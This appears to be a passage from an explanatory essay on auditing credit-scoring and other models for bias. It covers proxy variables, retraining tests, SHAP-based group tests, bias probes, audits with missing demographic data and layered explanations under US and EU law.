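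The objection that the models are old is stronger for the experiment with biographies, because Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards. Newer methods may not change the other results. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight sparse autoencoder designs released over about two years. The newer ones did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference.

Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues that researchers can read modern networks without an autoencoder. In an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, at least 99 per cent did. Cammarata calls the claim about modern networks a working hypothesis. Even if it holds for language models, a network could still spread information about race over hundreds of neurons that each have a clear meaning.

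### Encoding an attribute and using it

A network can encode race or gender without using it to make decisions. A classifier could identify speakers' gender from one layer of the Whisper grader with 85 per cent accuracy, but gender had almost no effect on scores (B = 1.02). A list of features that included "female speaker" would therefore have been misleading evidence of bias. Tschantz distinguishes between capacity and use for proxies, and the same distinction applies inside a network.

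It also means that a short list of features may correctly omit race. Marks and colleagues ranked features by their effect on the classifier's answers, so their list left out anything the classifier encoded but barely used. Tripathy and Buckmann ranked features by how closely they tracked race, so their list could include features with no effect on the decision. Someone investigating unequal treatment needs a ranking by effect. A ranking by association with race is more useful for judging whether a model could start to discriminate after further training.

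The two rankings can lead to different repairs. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off features in Gemma 2 9B to reduce its stereotypes about who does which job. Choosing features by their effect on the output reduced stereotypes about race and gender, and the model could still recognise which group a name suggested. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by correlation worked better. An auditor who tried only one ranking could therefore miss features that they would have found with the other.

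## What must accompany a short explanation for bias to stay visible?

A refusal letter gives the applicant a few claims to check. Somebody has to test the model and examine the bank's records to find out whether occupation works as a proxy, how approval rates differ between men and women, or what the bank trained its model to predict. Some of these tests also use explanations, but complete ones for thousands of people.

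### Training the model again with the protected attribute

Suppose an auditor suspects that occupation counts against the applicant partly because it carries information about gender. Tschantz describes a test for this that goes back at least to a Federal Trade Commission report. The auditor trains the model twice on the same data, once without gender and once with it, and compares the weight on occupation. If the weight is lower when gender is included, part of the weight in the model without gender came from occupation's information about gender.

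In a linear regression with only these two variables, both with a standard deviation of 1, the relationship is

weight without gender = weight with gender + g × r

where g is the weight that gender receives in the second model and r is its correlation with occupation. If occupation's weight in the second model is 0.10, g is 0.30 and r is 0.6, its weight in the first model is 0.28. Nearly two thirds of that weight came from gender.

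The test can also help with a proxy spread over many variables, such as the twenty small ones in the earlier invented score. If each of them helps to predict repayment within both groups, adding group membership leaves their weights at 0.1. If they matter only because together they reveal the group, all twenty weights fall to zero, while the weight on income falls only from 0.6 to 0.55. The bank's model and its approval rates are identical in both cases, so neither a complete list of the model's weights nor a comparison of approvals would show which case is true.

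The test works only if the training method selects the protected attribute over its proxy when both are available. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, divides the weight between variables that overlap. Tschantz gives the extreme case of two variables that are identical to each other and to the outcome. Ridge gives either variable a weight of 1 when it is used alone, but 0.5 to each when both are present. Whichever variable an auditor treats as the protected attribute, they will conclude that the other is its proxy. Lasso might drop either one. Averaging over retrained models would make the lasso result more stable, but identifying the proxy would still require knowledge of the subject.

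The test can also give false alarms, and this risk is higher for very short models. A model with room for only a few variables may drop one to make room for gender, even if that variable is unrelated to gender.

Checking whether a model's weights change when group membership is added requires the training data, the outcomes, each person's group and the ability to retrain the model, which outsiders rarely have. The test also misses much historical bias. If past refusals left one group with shorter credit records, and short records do predict default, adding group membership may leave the weight on credit record unchanged.

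### Guessing the group from the attributions

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, test a finished model by checking whether its attributions give away who belongs to which group:

1. Split the data into three parts and train the model on the first, unless it already exists.
2. Compute the SHAP value of every variable except the protected attribute for each person in the second part. Train another classifier to guess people's groups from these values.
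3. Measure the second classifier's AUC on the third part. If the attributions are unrelated to group, the AUC should be about 0.5.

Mougan and colleagues describe an AUC clearly above 0.5 as unequal treatment. The second classifier's weights suggest which variables are responsible for it. The test requires data on people's groups, but not on whether they repaid their loans.

Comparing the joint distribution of SHAP values between groups is stricter than comparing approval rates. SHAP values add up to the score, apart from a constant, so if their joint distribution is the same in both groups, the distribution of scores is too. But scores can have the same distribution even when SHAP values don't. Suppose a score is the sum of two variables. In one group the first averages 2 and the second −2, and in the other group the two variables are swapped. Scores and approval rates are the same in both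 groups, but the first variable adds an average of 2 points for one group and subtracts an average of 2 for the other.

In artificial data on 10,000 cases, when the outcome depended on a variable linked to the group, the AUC rose as that link grew stronger. When the outcome did not depend on the variable, the AUC stayed near 0.5, although classifiers trained on the variables themselves still flagged a possible proxy. The test therefore detects whether the model uses a proxy, not just whether the data contain a possible one.

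Mougan and colleagues then trained models on US census records and compared racial groups in pairs. These are some of the largest contrasts between the two kinds of test, with one income comparison for reference:

| What the model predicts | Groups compared | AUC from attributions | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Asian and Other | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Employment | Black and Other | 0.74 | 0.52 |
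| Same address a year ago | Asian and Mixed | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.68 | 0.50 |

In the last three rows, an auditor who looked only at predictions would have found almost no difference.

But failing this test is weak evidence of discrimination. A bank that applies one formula to everybody will fail if the groups differ on any variable in the formula, including income. All 36 census comparisons produced an AUC above 0.55, so "unequal treatment" in this sense is probably nearly universal. Passing the test doesn't rule out label bias either. If Black patients are sicker than white patients, a hospital algorithm that gave both groups the same distribution of attributions would still underestimate Black patients' needs.

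The features that the test identifies as sources of bias can also vary. Across the income comparisons, education stood out as a source of the difference. But in a separate check that used linear models to compare the White and Other groups, education had almost no weight in the second classifier, and class of worker had the most.

### Why the test needs every attribution

Mougan and colleagues say that the test should use the attributions of all variables. They did not try shorter lists, but by their reasoning, equal distributions of only four of the twenty-one attributions would no longer guarantee equal scores, because those four do not add up to the score.

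A shorter list also contains less information about the group, as in the invented score with twenty small variables. With enough applicants, an auditor would still detect a difference but would badly underestimate it.

In the worst case, shortening the list of attributions removes the signal completely. Mougan and colleagues describe a score that subtracts one yes-or-no variable from another. One group is everyone with the same answer to both. Neither attribution alone gives any information about a person's group, but the two together identify it exactly. The second classifier also has to be able to use such combinations. Logistic regression, which Mougan and colleagues used in most of their tests, would miss this one.

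Short models did better than shortened explanations. On the income data, decision trees with one or two levels had lower AUCs than larger trees. This is some evidence in favour of simple models, although a tree that uses one or two variables also gives the second classifier little information.

### Finding where the gap is largest

A gap of 15 points may come mostly from one part of the population, such as young people on low incomes. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a way to find such subgroups without seeing inside the model. The auditor picks one applicant from each group, say a man and a woman, and submits both applications. The bank replies with 1 if its model approves only the man, −1 if only the woman, and 0 if it makes the same decision for both.

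The average reply equals the disparity gap, no matter how the auditor pairs people. If the bank approves 70 per cent of men and 55 per cent of women, it will approve only the man in 31.5 per cent of random man-woman pairs and only the woman in 16.5 per cent, a difference of 15 percentage points. A "bias probe" describes how these replies vary. The audit report gives the overall gap, how its size and direction change with a variable such as income, and where it is largest.

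In models that Ajarra and Basu trained on the Florida COMPAS records, the estimated racial gap was larger for non-white defendants with several previous arrests. A short explanation that listed "previous arrests" would not have shown that the racial gap depended on them. In models trained on student records, the gender gap was larger among students who had failed classes or often went out.

These pairs are not matched, however. If the man earns twice as much as the woman, a difference in the decisions they receive may have nothing to do with gender. The most useful comparisons are between people with similar incomes, and even they may differ in other ways. Ajarra and Basu warn against reading the results as causal effects. Small groups are another problem, because chance alone will produce a large gap somewhere if an auditor checks enough of them. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural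 Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends statistical tests that adapt to a group's size and show when it is too small to support a conclusion.

The auditor needs to know each applicant's group, but not their repayment record. The method is also meant to protect the bank's model, and it reveals less than asking for every decision would. But a reply of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions, and with the approval rates above, 48 per cent of random pairs would produce one of those replies.

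The bank could also lie, so in a more robust version the auditor asks about several similar pairs and takes the most common reply. When an adversary could corrupt replies with a probability of 40 per cent, the average error in one estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The guarantee fails if the bank can falsify at least half of its replies.

### When the bank does not know everyone's group

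Suppose a bank approved 70 per cent of the 800 applicants it knows are men and 70 per cent of the 800 it knows are women, so its audit reports no gap. Another 400 applicants did not state their gender, and the bank approved 200 of them. If those 200 were all men and the 200 it refused were all women, the true approval rates would be 76 per cent for men and 56 per cent for women. If the reverse were true, the 20-point gap would favour women. Neither extreme is likely, but readers can work out these limits only if the audit includes the number of applicants whose gender is unknown and how many of them the bank approved.

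New York City already requires part of this. Under its Local Law 144, published bias audits of automated hiring tools must include the number of people in unknown categories and the source of the data, along with results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. Auditors may leave out categories that make up less than 2 per cent of the data.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, examined how missing information affects an audit's recommendation. On four prediction tasks with US census data, the audit compared an ordinary model with four methods of reducing disparities and recommended one of the five. Hiding some or all of the group labels from these methods changed the recommendation in 37.3 per cent of cases. Repeating the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it more often, in 53.8 per cent.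 The repeats also used different samples of people, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a reader who saw only the first would have blamed missing data for instability that the audit already had.

Missing labels may still cause harm. Tomar hid them from the methods but used them to measure the gaps, which a real auditor without them could not do.

The study also found that reporting race and sex separately can hide harm. One method sets different cut-offs for different groups so that their error rates match. It narrowed the gaps between groups, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. A report that gave only the gaps would have made this look like an improvement.

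Tomar proposes that audits disclose nine things. Three describe the comparison: which methods the auditor considered, how the auditor chose between them, and which of them gave identical predictions. Another three help readers judge the result: how much it changes when the audit is repeated with complete labels, how many labels are missing, and whether some groups lose more labels than others. The last three are the gaps for combined groups, the accuracy for the worst-served group, and how often a different group becomes the worst served. None requires new demographic data, and most need only a repeat run or another calculation. Tomar has not yet tested the standard with regulators or other intended readers.

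### A short list for the applicant and a full record for the auditor

Few applicants would want to read all this, and they don't have to. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, a 2021 workbook, distinguishes between explaining a particular result and explaining how an organisation designed and checked its system. A refusal letter explains only the result. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) recommends explanations that are "sparse but complete", state what the system optimises and link to records of its development.

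Kaminski and Malgieri (2020), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, apply a similar idea to European data protection law. They want organisations to produce "multi-layered explanations" through the impact assessments that the law already requires, because they consider the usual focus on a right to explanation too narrow. According to a summary of their paper, the layers include general information about the algorithm, explanations about groups, and a legal justification.

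For the invented bank, the layers might look like this:

| Reader | What the bank provides |
|---|---|
| Refused applicant | The main reasons from the model that made the decision, what the score predicts, and how to request more |
| Loan officer | The same reasons, with a warning about known disparities and about variables linked to a protected attribute |
| Public | Approval rates by group, the number of people whose group is unknown, and fidelity per group if the bank publishes a surrogate |
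| Auditor | Full attributions, training data, the choice of label, the results of retraining, and the reasons for including each variable |

In the Austrian phone contract case, the credit assessment firm told the customer that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records that an expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the customer needed much more: the personal data behind each factor, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to supply a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could verify the calculation. The EU court did not consider a bare formula intelligible enough for a customer, but an auditor could use one. Even all of this information would not have covered the training data or the choice of label.

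French law goes further for decisions by public bodies. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) reports that people have the right to request all the parameters applied to their case and, where appropriate, the weights given to them, even if a human made the final decision. A short explanation can therefore come first, with these details available on request.

Layered explanations help only if someone with power reads the deeper layers. If no regulator reads the full record, it would mostly help the bank appear transparent. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that an institution is accountable when it must justify its choices to someone who can penalise it. Individuals acting alone seldom have the information or expertise to hold institutions to account, so Gillis and Simons want institutions to answer to well-resourced regulators as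 well. Mike (2026) concludes that explanations are legally necessary for contesting automated decisions in the EU but insufficient without genuine human oversight and impact assessments.

### Cost, privacy and the law

For a large lender, cost is the weakest objection to retraining the model and computing full attributions, because the lender pays for the computing time once per model rather than once per applicant. A small lender that buys its model from a vendor may not be able to retrain it.

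Privacy is a more serious concern, because the auditor's record contains protected attributes and financial details for thousands of people. That is a good reason to show the record to a regulator rather than publish it. EU data protection authorities can demand such information, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy.

The hardest obstacle is getting data on people's protected groups. Every method here needs it, but US lenders generally may not ask for it except on mortgage applications. Estimating groups from names and addresses can hide much of a gap between them. If the estimates are wrong at random for 20 per cent of people in two groups of equal size, a 15-point gap appears as 9 points. Lenders also fear that using such data would itself count as discrimination. This fear applies most to the retraining test, which puts the protected attribute into a model, though not one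 that makes decisions. Bias probes could partly avoid the problem, because an outside auditor could hold the group data and the bank would need to see only the applications.

### If approval rates show the gap, why explain it?

Tschantz cites some legal scholars and computer scientists who argue that how a proxy works matters little if it produces the same results as using race directly. Tschantz also says that, as of 2022, the US employment regulator had a policy of bringing disparate impact cases only when overall selection rates showed a disparity. On this view, an auditor should compare approval rates and does not need explanations.

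This is largely right for detecting a gap. Comparing approval rates is simpler than any of the tests above. The comparison can miss opposing effects that cancel out, as in the census comparisons, but people disagree about whether such effects are unfair when outcomes are equal.

But you can't tell from a gap alone what caused it, and the remedy depends on the cause. If women's approval rate is 15 points lower because occupation is a proxy for gender, the bank can replace that variable. If the label is wrong, replacing occupation may do little, and the bank needs to predict something else, as the hospital algorithm's manufacturer did. If past refusals shortened women's credit records, the bank may need other evidence that they can repay. Explanations help with the first problem much more than with the other two.

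The cause also matters under the new US credit rule, which forbids neutral criteria only if they are deliberate proxies. Retraining the model can provide evidence that a variable works as a proxy. But as Tschantz notes, experiments on a training method do not show whether the people who chose it wanted to exploit a proxy. To determine intent, the investigator would need the bank's records of why it picked the method and variables.
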